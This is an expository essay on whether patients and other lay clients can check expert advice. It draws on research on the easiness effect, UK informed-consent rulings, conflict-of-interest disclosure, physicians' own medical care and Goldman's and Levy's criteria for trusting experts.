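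Afterwards the students rated how far they agreed that the video was scientifically correct, that they understood the physics concept, and that they did not need to learn more about it. On a scale where 1 meant full agreement and 5 none, the average was 1.66 after the false video and 1.71 after the correct one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Although they were just as confident, the students who had watched the false video chose 65% of the test answers that fitted the misconception, compared with 35% in the other group.

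Both videos ended with an exercise that gave students about five minutes to use the explanation to work out why a bicycle speeds up when it goes downhill. The exercise did not reveal the error to the students who had watched the false video, at least not enough to lower their confidence. Since every student got the exercise, the study can't show how they would have felt without it.

The researchers had expected the false video to produce more confidence than the correct one, but it did not. They point out that the misconception they chose agrees with everyday experience, so students might have been more likely to resist a stranger one. The students were future primary school teachers at one German university, and they may have trusted a video because it was part of a study. But patients also have reasons to trust what a dentist shows them, and "small holes become big holes" agrees with everyday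 experience at least as well as the idea of stored force.

### When an explanation is easy

Asking advisers to use plain words may make empty explanations less attractive, but research on what psychologists call the easiness effect suggests that it also has a drawback. For *The seduction of easiness* (2012), Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues gave lay readers short texts that argued for causal claims about medical issues. Some texts contained many technical terms, and others used familiar words instead. Both versions dealt with the same complex question, so judging either required the same expertise.

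People who read the easy version agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own judgement and were less inclined to consult an expert. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) write in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* that understanding information does not give a reader the background knowledge needed to evaluate it. The reader may assume that the subject is simple because the text is. An easy text may also feel familiar, and people tend to take familiar statements for true ones.

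Scharrer and three colleagues found the same pattern in 2017 with real articles, some written for the public and some for experts. Their paper suggests that a simplified account may lead readers to think they already have a fairly complete picture. Times Higher Education reported it under the headline *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. A commentator in Chemistry World (*Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era*) objected that 73 participants were too few to support so large a conclusion. That was a reasonable complaint about one study, but the effect has since appeared in several others.

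Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 German students animated videos about psychological research. One group heard the original scientific abstracts and the other heard plain-language summaries of the same studies. On a scale from 1 to 7, the plain-language group gave higher ratings for credibility (5.16 against 4.56) and for confidence in their own ability to evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11). The groups did not clearly differ in whether they felt able to make a decision without further information (3.14 against 2.92). The last four figures are all below the midpoint of the scale, so even the students who heard the plain-language summaries were not very sure of themselves.

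There is also evidence on the other side. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues varied the easiness and scientific style of summaries for 1,467 lay readers, and found that scientific style mattered more for trust. Salzmann and colleagues discuss an earlier study of written summaries, in which readers of the plain versions were more interested in seeing the full article. Scharrer and colleagues gave texts on the causes of climate change to 43 students who strongly believed that humans were responsible, and easiness made a difference only if the text agreed with that belief. A patient who already thinks that every hole needs filling may therefore be more easily swayed by an easy argument for a filling than by an easy argument for waiting.

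### The dilemma for plain-language rules

If a regulator required dentists to explain treatment in words the patient knows, the likely effect would depend on what is wrong with their explanations.

| The explanation | In technical language | In plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | The client assumes that the terms supply the reason | The client is more likely to notice that something is missing |
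| Gives a full but mistaken reason | The client finds it harder to follow and is readier to ask another expert | The client follows it, believes it more and trusts his own judgement |

The rule would help patients whose dentists have no real reason for their advice, because the dentists could no longer use jargon to hide this, but it could do harm when a dentist's reason is clear and mistaken. In Zurich, the patient's best chance to find out that he needed no filling was to see a second dentist. He is less likely to see one if a plain explanation makes him feel that he can judge the matter himself.

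Technical language can alert lay people that they haven't understood an explanation, an advantage its critics tend to overlook. A patient who doesn't understand the word "lesion", for example, knows that he doesn't. In their first three studies, Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made people more inclined to seek an expert's advice before deciding whether the explanation was true.

It would still be a mistake to recommend jargon. Besides checking an explanation, a patient needs to learn from it what the dentist will do to his tooth, what it will cost and what to do at home. He also can't correct a false statement about his own life if jargon keeps him from recognising it. Jargon also hides the fact that a dentist has nothing to say. The evidence that plain language does harm is also weaker than it may look. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and most participants were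 reading or watching something on their own, whereas a patient is already with an expert. A plain explanation would probably make him less willing to see a second expert, but these studies did not test that.

A regulator might keep the rule and add a warning, but the kinds of warning researchers have tried have had modest results. According to Salzmann and colleagues, telling readers that a claim was controversial made them agree with it less and trust their own decision less, but did not make them keener to consult an expert. Explicitly stating that the topic was complex only partly reduced the easiness effect. The students in their own experiment did no better after a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the effect and how to resist it, although a longer or more demanding lesson might have worked.

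A dentist's plain explanation could instead include the fact that would count against her advice. "Some dentists would leave this alone and look again in a year" is as easy to understand as anything else she says. It gives the patient a specific question to ask somebody else, which is more useful than a general warning to be careful. But a dentist who believes that shallow decay needs drilling may not think to say it, and a greedy one will leave it out. So a plain-language rule can improve patients' understanding, but a regulator would be wrong to count it as protection against bad advice.

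### Hopeful patients and satisfied patients

An unnecessary filling costs a few hundred francs. A patient with incurable cancer who believes treatment may cure him could accept months of side effects for a benefit it can't give, or put off things he would have done had he known.

This belief is common. *Clinicians' and Advanced Cancer Patients' Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* reports that 74% of 986 patients with advanced cancer had an inaccurate idea of whether treatment could cure them. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, a study of advanced lung cancer that surgeons could not remove, 58% of patients put the chance of a cure above three in four, compared with 6% of oncologists.

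*Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients* reports interviews with 90 patients and their 28 oncologists, held immediately after appointments at which the disease had progressed or the patient's condition had got worse. Even then, 73% of the patients put their chance of a cure above 50%. Patients and oncologists agreed about curability little more often than they would have by chance. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two people always agree, was 0.017.

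These patients had not necessarily misunderstood an explanation. Nearly nine in ten wanted their oncologist to tell them their prognosis, but only about a third of those said they had heard it at that appointment. Most also wanted the oncologist to try to keep up their hope. Some patients may have heard the truth and been unable to accept it, or may have given the interviewer the answer they hoped was true. An oncologist who wants to avoid a painful conversation can also do so easily, because a patient who believes he will recover may not ask.

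Patients' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they have understood. In the study of 986 patients, those with more favourable expectations of survival and quality of life were more satisfied with their oncologists' care. This association could have several causes. Oncologists may win approval by sounding hopeful, hopeful people may rate everyone more generously, and patients who feel better may be both more hopeful and more generous in their ratings. But a hospital that rewarded its doctors for high satisfaction scores could reward some of them for leaving patients with false hopes. Minichsdorfer, Zeller and colleagues (2020), in *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients*, found that 92% of 101 patients in Vienna were satisfied with the information their oncologists had given them before treatment. When nearly everyone is satisfied, a doctor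 can't use satisfaction to identify the patients who have misunderstood.

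## Questions, disclosure and informed consent

A patient who can't see what an explanation leaves out can still ask what is missing. Many people hope that clients can oversee professional advice themselves if they ask good questions, the adviser discloses whatever bears on the decision, and nothing happens until the client agrees.

### What the answers let a client check

| Question to the dentist | What the patient can do with the answer |
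|---|---|
| Aims and alternatives: "What happens if we leave it for a year?" | Compare the options with what he wants, and ask another dentist about an option he had not heard of |
| Confidence: "How sure are you, and what would change your mind?" | Look for the fact she names, or see later whether her prediction came true |
| Interests: "Do you earn more if I have the filling?" | Compare the answer with her price list |
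| Technical grounds: "How deep does the decay go?" | Very little by himself, but another dentist can check it |

The question about waiting was probably the best one the patient in Zurich could have asked, because the guidelines recommended waiting. A patient needs no dental knowledge to ask it, and it applies to almost any treatment. But a dentist who believes in early drilling will tell the patient that the spot will grow, and the patient can't check that.

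A patient learns more by asking a dentist what would change her mind than by asking how confident she is. If she says she is 90% sure and turns out to be wrong, she may still have been right to say 90%, since she expected to be wrong one time in ten. But she might also say that she would wait if an older X-ray showed the same spot at the same size. The patient can then ask his previous dentist for that X-ray, although he will need a dentist to compare the two.

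A patient has to take a dentist's technical answer on trust, but it can still be worth having. A second dentist with the same X-ray can contradict "It has gone through the enamel" if it is false, whereas "It looks nasty" is too vague for anyone to contradict. If the patient writes the answer down, a trained person can check it even though he can't. A dentist who knows that her answer can be checked may also look at the X-ray more carefully before she gives it.

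### The question he does not know to ask

The most useful technical question in Zurich was whether the decay had gone beyond the enamel, since the guidelines advised against drilling if it had not. To think of asking this, the patient would have to know that a tooth has layers and that dentists treat decay differently depending on its depth, which is already a good part of the knowledge that separates a patient from a dentist.

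The UK Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who was pregnant and had diabetes, was anxious about whether she could deliver her baby vaginally. She had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor, Dr McLellan, did not mention this risk or discuss a caesarean section with her, and the baby suffered injuries at birth.

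In an earlier case, *Sidaway*, judges had given weight to whether the patient had questioned the doctor. The UK Supreme Court called this "profoundly unsatisfactory", pointing out that a patient "may not know that there is anything to ask about". Patients who already know about the risks can more easily ask the specific questions that oblige the doctor to answer, so those who most need the information are the least likely to get it. Courts would also have to draw very fine distinctions between asking a question and expressing a worry, as Mrs Montgomery had done. And few patients are confident enough in front of a doctor to ask everything they would like to.

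A printed list of questions can help with some of this by reminding a nervous patient to ask what the alternatives are and what happens if he does nothing. It could even include "Do the guidelines recommend this for a tooth like mine?", which a patient can ask without knowing what the guidelines say. But a general list would only have prompted Mrs Montgomery to ask about risks, and she might have received a general answer. A list for pregnant women with diabetes could include shoulder dystocia, but someone with medical training would have to write it, and the patient would then be relying on that person as well as on the doctor.

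The patient can also ask the dentist what he should have asked. This can help if she is honest and has forgotten to mention something, but not if she has never heard of the guideline or would rather not discuss it.

### What informed consent requires

Since the judges' ruling in *Montgomery*, a doctor must take reasonable care to make sure the patient knows of any material risks in the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives, even if the patient does not ask. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

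Whether a risk is material depends on the patient's circumstances as well as the probability of harm. The UK Supreme Court discussed an Australian case in which a patient was already blind in one eye and the treatment carried a risk of blindness in the other. The risk mattered much more to her than it would have to someone with two good eyes, because she could have lost her sight altogether. Similarly, a trumpeter might care a great deal about a one per cent chance of a numb lip after dental work, even though most patients might care little about it.

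Before *Montgomery*, a doctor who had not told a patient about a risk could defend herself under the *Bolam* test by showing that a responsible body of doctors would also have said nothing. The judges in *Montgomery* accepted that it takes medical skill to know the risks of an operation, but not to decide whether the patient should hear about them. Doctors who disagree about whether to tell a patient may differ only in how much they respect their patients.

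The doctor also has to make herself understood. She does not fulfil her duty by "bombarding" the patient with technical information that she can't reasonably expect the patient to grasp, or getting a signature on a form. She may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not merely because she thinks it would lead the patient to make the wrong choice. Dr McLellan had withheld the risk of shoulder dystocia for much the same reason. She believed that most women told about it would ask for a caesarean, and that this would usually be against their interests.

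A patient may decline to discuss the risks, but an adult of sound mind who makes the choice accepts responsibility for it and must live with the result. The judges thought this fair partly because patients can now find reliable information on the internet and elsewhere. They called it "manifestly untenable" to assume by default that patients can't understand medical matters. Rejecting that assumption is reasonable as a rule about respect, but a patient who understands a risk may still be unable to tell whether his doctor has estimated it correctly.

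### Who decides what the alternatives are

*Montgomery* did not settle who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court answered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Mr McCulloch, who was 39, went into hospital with chest pains. The cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, considered whether he had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. She did not prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and pericarditis had not been clearly diagnosed. He went home a few days later and died the next day after a cardiac arrest.

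The patient's family argued that the doctor should have told him the drug was an option, and that he would have taken it and survived. The expert witnesses said that some doctors would have prescribed it, but that a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision. The judges unanimously found that she had not been negligent. Whether a treatment is a reasonable alternative is a matter of professional judgement, to which the *Bolam* test still applies.

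The judges gave a hypothetical example in which a patient's condition has ten possible treatments and the doctor decides that only four are reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports her in ruling out the other six, she need not mention them. She must tell the patient about all four remaining treatments, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable too.

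There are good reasons for this rule. Without it, a doctor might have to describe treatments she considers clinically inappropriate, and the patient would have to choose from a longer list that he is no better able to assess. The judges also thought doctors would otherwise find it hard to know in advance what the law expected of them.

But the rule lets doctors leave out that other doctors would advise something else, which a patient would very much like to know. Suppose a British dentist shows a patient a cavity that some dentists would drill at once and others would leave for now. If a responsible body of dentists agrees with her that waiting is unreasonable, she can recommend a filling without telling him that others would wait. The shallow decay in Zurich was different, because the guidelines were clear and a dentist would have trouble finding responsible support for ruling out a year's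 wait. The rule is most likely to keep an alternative from the patient when experts disagree, which is also when he has most to gain from a second opinion.

### Permission and quality control

Consent gives a dentist permission to do something to a patient's body that would otherwise be an assault. Many people also hope that it works as quality control, with informed patients refusing bad treatment.

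A patient can consent to treatment without being able to judge whether the advice behind it is good. Suppose one of the fifty dentists in Zurich tells the patient that he has a small spot of decay, that she recommends a filling, that the drilling carries certain risks, and that he could instead wait a year, though she thinks the spot will probably grow. He understands all this and freely agrees. But he doesn't need the filling, and he accepted it because he believed her forecast that the spot would grow.

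Consent works better as quality control when the advice depends on what the patient wants, because a patient can correct a doctor's mistake about her wishes without finding an error in the medicine. Mrs Montgomery's doctor could have been right about every probability and still have recommended the wrong kind of delivery for a woman who feared an emergency in labour more than she feared surgery.

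A hospital that reviews its consent procedures should decide whether it wants to obtain valid permission or reduce unnecessary operations. For valid permission, it can check whether patients knew what they were agreeing to. To reduce unnecessary operations, it has to ask someone with training to review the operations, including those to which patients gladly agreed.

### Whether patients understand

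Patients need some understanding of a treatment even to give permission for it, and they often have little. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) cites several studies that tested what patients knew about their own treatment. In one, only 3% of patients awaiting a procedure to widen a narrowed heart artery understood the procedure. In another, 19% of patients with colorectal cancer understood that chemotherapy was unlikely to cure them.

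Those patients may have had poor explanations. But in a third study, from 1992, a neurosurgeon held teaching sessions for 106 patients about to have neck or lower-back operations, and they averaged only 43.5% on a simple written test immediately afterwards. This is discouraging, but a patient can fail a question about anatomy and still know what he needs to know to decide, and a frightened person may learn more over several days than in one session. Each study also covered a particular group, so we can't infer from them how well patients understand treatment in general.

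Some clinicians use a method called teach-back, in which the patient repeats the advice in his own words and the clinician corrects any mistakes. A dental patient who thinks that "come back in a year" means "come back if it hurts" will reveal this when he repeats the advice. This is a better check than asking him whether he has understood, since he may say yes out of politeness.

In teach-back, the dentist judges whether the patient has explained the treatment correctly. If she wrongly believes that every shallow cavity needs drilling, she will correct a patient who says that his could probably wait. A hospital could therefore get excellent teach-back results even if all the patients were about to have the wrong operation.

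### An exact message or a simple one

A dentist who wants her patient to understand sometimes has to choose between an accurate statement that he will misinterpret and a simpler one that isn't quite true. She could accurately say, "You have early decay in the enamel, which often stops but sometimes progresses", but he may hear only "decay" and ask for a filling. If she says "It isn't really decay yet", he will probably make the right decision, but for a false reason.

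Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, examine this choice with a simple model of a public campaign. They assume that the expert is competent and well-meaning but can issue only one message, since conflicting messages would damage her credibility. Some people can follow complex reasoning and others can't, and some trust her and others don't. They respond as follows:

| Listener | Complex, accurate message | Simple, inaccurate message |
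|---|---|---|
| Follows the reasoning, trusts the expert | Accepts it | Notices the inaccuracy and ignores it |
| Follows the reasoning, distrusts the expert | Ignores it | Notices the inaccuracy and rejects it |
| Can't follow the reasoning, trusts the expert | Ignores it | Accepts it |
| Can't follow the reasoning, distrusts the expert | Rejects it | Ignores it |

People reject a message, in the sense used here, if they end up believing the advice less than before. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the numbers of people in the four rows, from top to bottom. The accurate message wins over *a* people and puts off *d*, so its net effect is *a* − *d*. The net effect of the simple message is *c* − *b*. The accurate message is better when *a* − *d* is greater than *c* − *b*, or equivalently when *a* + *b* is greater than *c* + *d*, which happens when more than half the public can follow the reasoning.

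How much people trust the expert doesn't affect whether the accurate or the simple message is better, but it does affect whether she should say anything at all. If 60 people in 100 can follow the reasoning and nobody trusts her, the accurate message puts off 40 people and the simple one puts off 60. The accurate message is the better of the two, but saying nothing would be better than either.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo use the example of advice on face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Spain and Italy required people to wear masks both indoors and outdoors, whereas the United Kingdom required them only indoors. The stricter rule was easier to remember, but it made little sense to someone walking alone. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also warn that inaccurate messages may increase suspicion of experts in the long run, an effect the model does not cover.

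A dentist talking to one patient can tailor her explanation more freely than a government addressing a whole population. She can start with "It's a small spot, and I'd leave it alone", find out what he has understood, and add the detail about enamel if he wants it. Her first explanation is simple without being false. If she instead tells him that he has no decay, he may stop trusting her when another dentist finds some, and may then accept a filling from the second dentist because that dentist seems to have been more honest with him.

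The model also measures success by how many people agree with the expert. That is reasonable if she is right, as the model assumes, but the patient can't assume that she is. A dentist who drills too much could use the same calculation to choose the wording that sells the most fillings.

### Disclosing a financial interest

A client might do better with a simple fact about the adviser, such as that she earns more if he accepts her recommendation. He can understand this without training, and the suspicion it raises is often partly justified. US doctors who charge a fee for each service usually earn more from a caesarean section than from a vaginal birth. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) cites an average difference of $500 from one study and a more recent estimate of $380.

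It is hard for a patient to know how to act on a disclosed conflict of interest. Suppose that every dentist in Zurich had told the patient, "I earn more if you have a filling than if you don't." This would have been true of the 50 who recommended fillings and of the 130 who did not. The disclosure would give him a reason to be careful with all of them, but he couldn't use it to work out which recommendations to refuse. If he refused every filling, he would sooner or later refuse one that he needed.

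Disclosing a conflict of interest may even do harm. A dentist who has disclosed one may feel that the patient has had fair warning and press her recommendation harder. She may also exaggerate because she expects him to discount her advice. Some patients might find it awkward to refuse because refusing would look like an accusation. A mother in labour who is told about the difference in fees has little chance of getting an independent second opinion before she has to decide.

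Changing an adviser's incentives may work better than disclosing them. Johnson and Rehavi compared births in California hospitals with and without a financial incentive to operate. In hospitals owned by a large health insurer, nearly all the doctors were salaried and the hospital bore the cost of surgery, so neither gained from an unnecessary caesarean. Mothers who were not physicians had fewer caesareans there than in hospitals with the incentive. They did not have to interpret a disclosure to benefit, although other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the result.

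Mothers who were physicians had about the same caesarean rate in both kinds of hospital, after adjustment for risk. This suggests that medical training can protect a patient from an adviser's financial interest.

### What full training would buy

If patients can't oversee their doctors mainly because they lack knowledge, doctors should get much better care when they are patients. Frakes and colleagues tested this with ten years of records from the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. The records identified nearly 35,000 military physicians, both when they treated patients and when they were patients themselves.

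The researchers compared physicians with other military officers, whose pay and working days were broadly similar. They adjusted for age, sex, race, rank, past use of health care and other illnesses, and compared patients at the same base in the same year. Everyone had the same insurance plan, and active-duty patients paid nothing for treatment. The researchers also compared physicians' families with other officers' families, assuming that a doctor would pass on some knowledge at home.

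The study covered care that guidelines discourage, such as a chest X-ray before eye surgery, and care that they recommend, such as yearly checks for people with diabetes. Including both kinds was sensible because physicians who were simply healthier, or who disliked treatment, would receive less of both. Well-informed patients should receive less of the first and more of the second.

| Care | Baseline rate | Estimated difference for physicians | Clearly more than chance? |
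|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean, all births | 31.0% | −1.7 points | No |
| Caesarean, excluding twins, breech births and mothers with an earlier caesarean | 18.4% | −2.9 points | Yes |
| Chest X-ray before low-risk surgery | 9.6% | −2.2 points | Yes |
| Any unnecessary test before low-risk surgery | 35.1% | −0.5 points | No |
| All recommended yearly diabetes checks | 57.8% | +0.6 points | No |
| Statins for at least 80% of the year, with cardiovascular disease | 46.7% | −1.7 points | No |
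| Days covered by blood-pressure medicine in the first year | 72.3% | +1.9 points | Yes |

The physicians did slightly better on some measures and no better on others. For care that guidelines discourage, the differences were generally less than a fifth of the gap between what other patients received and what the guidelines recommend. The differences for physicians' families were similarly small, and the physicians' children were slightly more likely to have had several of the recommended vaccinations.

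Some of these estimates are imprecise. The true difference for the diabetes checks could plausibly be from 3.8 points worse to 5 points better. Even at the favourable end, more than 30% of physicians with diabetes would have missed part of the recommended care.

Other researchers have reported larger differences. Johnson and Rehavi studied births in California and Texas and found that physicians were 7–9% less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated mothers. They also cite a Swiss survey from 1993 in which physicians reported having one of seven major operations a third less often than other people. However, the survey relied on physicians' own reports, and the physicians may also have been healthier or less willing to have surgery.

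The two American studies' estimates for caesareans are closer than their conclusions suggest. Where Frakes and colleagues found a clear difference, it was 6–15% of the usual rate, and Johnson and Rehavi's estimate from California and Texas falls within that range. Frakes and colleagues call the difference modest because the World Health Organization had suggested a rate of 10–15%, less than half the American rate. Johnson and Rehavi say the best rate is unknown. They also found that physician mothers and their babies had fewer health problems, which is a good reason to take even a small difference seriously.

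### Why physicians do only slightly better

One explanation, which Frakes and colleagues suggest, is that patients may generally defer to their doctor's recommendation, even when they know nearly as much as the doctor does. They cite a study of shoppers that makes this more plausible. Pharmacists chose a generic headache medicine about 91% of the time, compared with about 74% for the average customer. Pharmacists shopping for themselves have no adviser to defer to, and their knowledge seems to make a large difference. But they are also spending their own money, whereas the military patients paid nothing for a needless blood test.

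Routine may explain as much as deference does. If a clinic orders the same blood tests before every operation, a physician can avoid them only by objecting, and she may decide a harmless test isn't worth an argument. She would probably object to an unnecessary operation. This could be why the Swiss survey found a larger difference, although it did not test this explanation.

The results for medicines have less to do with judging advice. The physicians in the study went without the medicine on roughly a quarter of days in the first year, but a physician can forget her blood-pressure tablets without having been deceived about them. In a report on the study in CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, a researcher on drug treatment said that knowledge is only one of many things that affect whether people take what their doctors prescribe. Another doctor mentioned a habit in the profession of "toughing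 it out". The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether physicians could spot bad advice, and a poor reason to conclude that training would be useless to a patient who wanted to check a diagnosis.

Most physicians are also outside their own field when they are patients. A heart specialist in labour knows more obstetrics than a tax lawyer, but much less than her obstetrician. In California and Texas, physicians in the most relevant specialties had the lowest caesarean rates. Frakes and colleagues also estimated a larger difference for obstetricians and gynaecologists, but there were too few births in their families to be sure. If relevant training matters this much, results for the average physician understate what knowledge could achieve. But a leaflet and a list of questions could not bring an ordinary patient to a specialist's level.

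A well-informed patient may also get better treatment without having to challenge anyone. In Johnson and Rehavi's model, an obstetrician who recommends an unnecessary caesarean risks annoying a patient who knows it is unnecessary, and so has a reason to be more careful with patients who seem likely to know. On this account, physicians who are patients benefit partly because their doctors expect them to notice bad advice. Frakes and colleagues found no sign of this in the military records. Physicians gained no more from their knowledge off base, where doctors were more likely to earn a fee for each service, than on base, where doctors earned salaries.

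## Judging the adviser instead of the advice

A patient with no dental training can still find out something about his dentist. He can ask how long she has practised, whether other dentists agree with her, what she earns from a filling and how her earlier patients have fared. He can use this indirect assessment even when he can't follow any step of her explanation.

Goldman lists five sources of such evidence. A client can use four of them without hearing experts argue: whether other experts agree with the adviser, the credentials and ratings they have given her, her interests and biases, and her track record. The fifth is how rival experts conduct themselves in argument.

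### When another expert agrees

A patient can easily find out whether a second dentist agrees with the first, but the value of the second opinion depends on why they agree, which is harder to find out.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is therefore as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from hearing a follower repeat him. Similarly, a rumour becomes no more credible when another person passes it on.

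His general rule is that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is likelier to agree when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 200 patients need a filling, so that each patient starts with even odds. A dentist recommends a filling to 80% of those who need one and 20% of those who don't, which makes 80 patients and 20 patients. A patient who hears her recommend a filling therefore has a 0.80 chance of needing it. These 100 patients then see a second dentist:

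| The second dentist | Agrees about those who need a filling | Agrees about those who don't | Chance that a patient needs the filling if both recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently and equally well | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 64 in 68, or 0.94 |
| Always follows the first | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 in 100, or 0.80 |
| Follows the first 40% of the time, at random | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 32 in 40, or 0.80 |
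| Depends partly on the first | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72 in 84, or 0.86 |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The first recommendation multiplies the patient's odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The partly dependent dentist agrees with 90% of the first dentist's correct recommendations and 60% of her mistaken ones, so this agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds are now 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. For the dentists in the two middle rows, the second multiplier is 1.

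A patient might think the dentist in the third row is independent because she rejects most of her colleague's recommendations, but she is as likely to agree with a bad one as with a good one. Goldman calls such an expert a non-discriminating reflector.

An expert can avoid merely echoing another by gathering her own evidence, or by examining the first expert's reasons and looking for facts that would undermine them. A patient can help by not telling the second dentist what the first one advised. In Zurich, 50 of 180 dentists recommended an unnecessary filling to the same patient. If he had chosen two of them at random and not told the second about the first one's advice, both would have recommended a filling about 8% of the time. If the second had simply agreed with the first, the figure would have been 28%.

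Counting experts can therefore mislead a client badly. Suppose a dentist and nine loyal followers recommend a filling, while two independent dentists, each as accurate as the first, advise against it. The first recommendation multiplies the odds that the patient needs the filling by 4, the followers add nothing, and each independent dentist divides the odds by 4. Starting from even odds, the patient has a 0.20 chance of needing the filling, although ten of the twelve dentists recommended it.

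A client seldom knows how far experts rely on one another for their opinions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may assume that experts form their opinions independently. Goldman replied that two people in the same field often take their views from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. Two dentists, for example, may have had the same teacher. But Goldman allows that a novice may reasonably expect scientists to criticise one another, and so to be at least partly independent.

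### Credentials and ratings

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement among experts. A dental school gives a student a degree when it judges that she has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. A patient who uses the degree as evidence has to know that it is genuine, that it covers his problem and that the school's standards are good. He can usually check whether it is genuine, but he needs to rely on other experts to judge the standards.

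If a whole field is mistaken, as phrenology was, its credentials show only that a person has learned its mistakes. Goldman cites a book in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically very doubtful despite their credentials.

Good credentials may not help a client choose between advisers who all have them, as the dentists in Zurich did. A degree also shows only what someone knew when she earned it, and she may have stopped reading the guidelines since.

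Patients who rate a dentist can report whether she was gentle, punctual and clear about the price, but they may not know whether the treatment was necessary. Someone who has had an unnecessary filling may give her five stars because the tooth has not hurt since.

### Interests and biases

A client can often learn about an adviser's interests more easily than about her competence. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is sensible to believe the other. An interest can also distort an honest person's judgement. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defendants regularly hire in a certain kind of case. She has a financial reason to testify strongly for the defence in the current case, because her reputation as a defence witness depends on it.

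He also cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Among reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored reports mainly on their more promising drugs, so the gap is not an exact measure of bias. But a reader learns little when a company's report is not unfavourable, since 95% of them were not. An unfavourable report from a company would be more informative.

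A patient can usually give more weight to a dentist who advises waiting than to one who recommends a filling, because the first gives up a fee and is less likely to be motivated by greed. Her advice could still be wrong, and it is weaker evidence of her honesty if her diary is full, since she then loses less by turning work away.

This evidence helps little when every adviser has the same interest, as dentists do if they all charge for fillings. Clients also have trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares, because the other members they ask may have it too. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. He adds that a field that excludes some points of view may fail to collect relevant evidence or to see its significance.

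### How a track record becomes visible

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. But the novice would seem to need the expert's knowledge to tell whether her past answers were right.

Sometimes a lay person can't judge an expert's claim when it is made but can check it later, as with an eclipse forecast on the day of the eclipse. If an astronomer's forecasts keep coming true, people can infer that she knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy.

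Repairs can work in the same way. The owner of a broken air-conditioning system may have no idea how to fix it, but he can see whether it runs after the technician's visit. Goldman adds that the repaired system should recover faster than an untreated one. This condition is important in medicine because colds go away without treatment, so a doctor hasn't shown that she can cure them even if all her patients recover.

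The client also has to rule out luck. A doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. But if 1,000 financial advisers each toss a coin every year for five years to predict whether the stock market will rise or fall, about 31 of them will be right every time. Those 31 may advertise their records, and a client who sees only the advertisements will be impressed.

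An expert's good record can also support trust in other people. If proven experts train others, it is reasonable to expect the trainees to have similar knowledge. Proven experts can also say whom else they consider competent. A patient may therefore have some reason to trust a young dentist with no record of her own.

Goldman concedes that clients can only occasionally get this evidence. A juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses. Levy points out that even a visible success may be irrelevant to the client's question. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the car stops properly, you have evidence that he can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Asking how often your friends' mechanics recommend new pads may not help, because your friends may drive differently.

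A dental patient can tell whether a filling stays in and doesn't hurt, so he can gradually learn whether his dentist is good at fillings. But he does not learn whether he needed them, so a dentist who skilfully drills healthy teeth could have an excellent reputation.

### Anderson's criteria and Levy's objection

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asked how a democracy can be legitimate when its citizens depend on expert testimony. According to Levy, she argued that citizens have a "second-order capacity" to tell reliable experts from unreliable ones. They can consider whether an expert argues responsibly, and they can look up the expert's place in a hierarchy of expertise. People with bachelor's degrees are at the bottom, followed by those with master's degrees, those with doctorates, active researchers, and winners of major grants and awards. Anderson thought that ordinary people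 could find most of this with a simple web search. She thought the main difficulty was that political division made them less disposed to use such criteria.

Levy agrees that these criteria and Goldman's are the right ones, and that people already use them. But he denies that they can show that one novice trusts the right experts and another the wrong ones. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A novice most needs the criteria when apparent experts keep disagreeing and he does not know whom to trust.
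2. In such disputes, both sides can usually point to credentials, supporters and successes, and each can accuse the other of bias.
3. To choose between them, he would have to judge whose supporters are independent, whose funding distorts their work, and whose successes are genuine and relevant.
4. These judgements require expertise that he does not have.
5. Experts who settle questions outside their own fields are unreliable, and a novice who does so is at least as unreliable.
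6. The criteria therefore cannot justify his choice when he most needs them.

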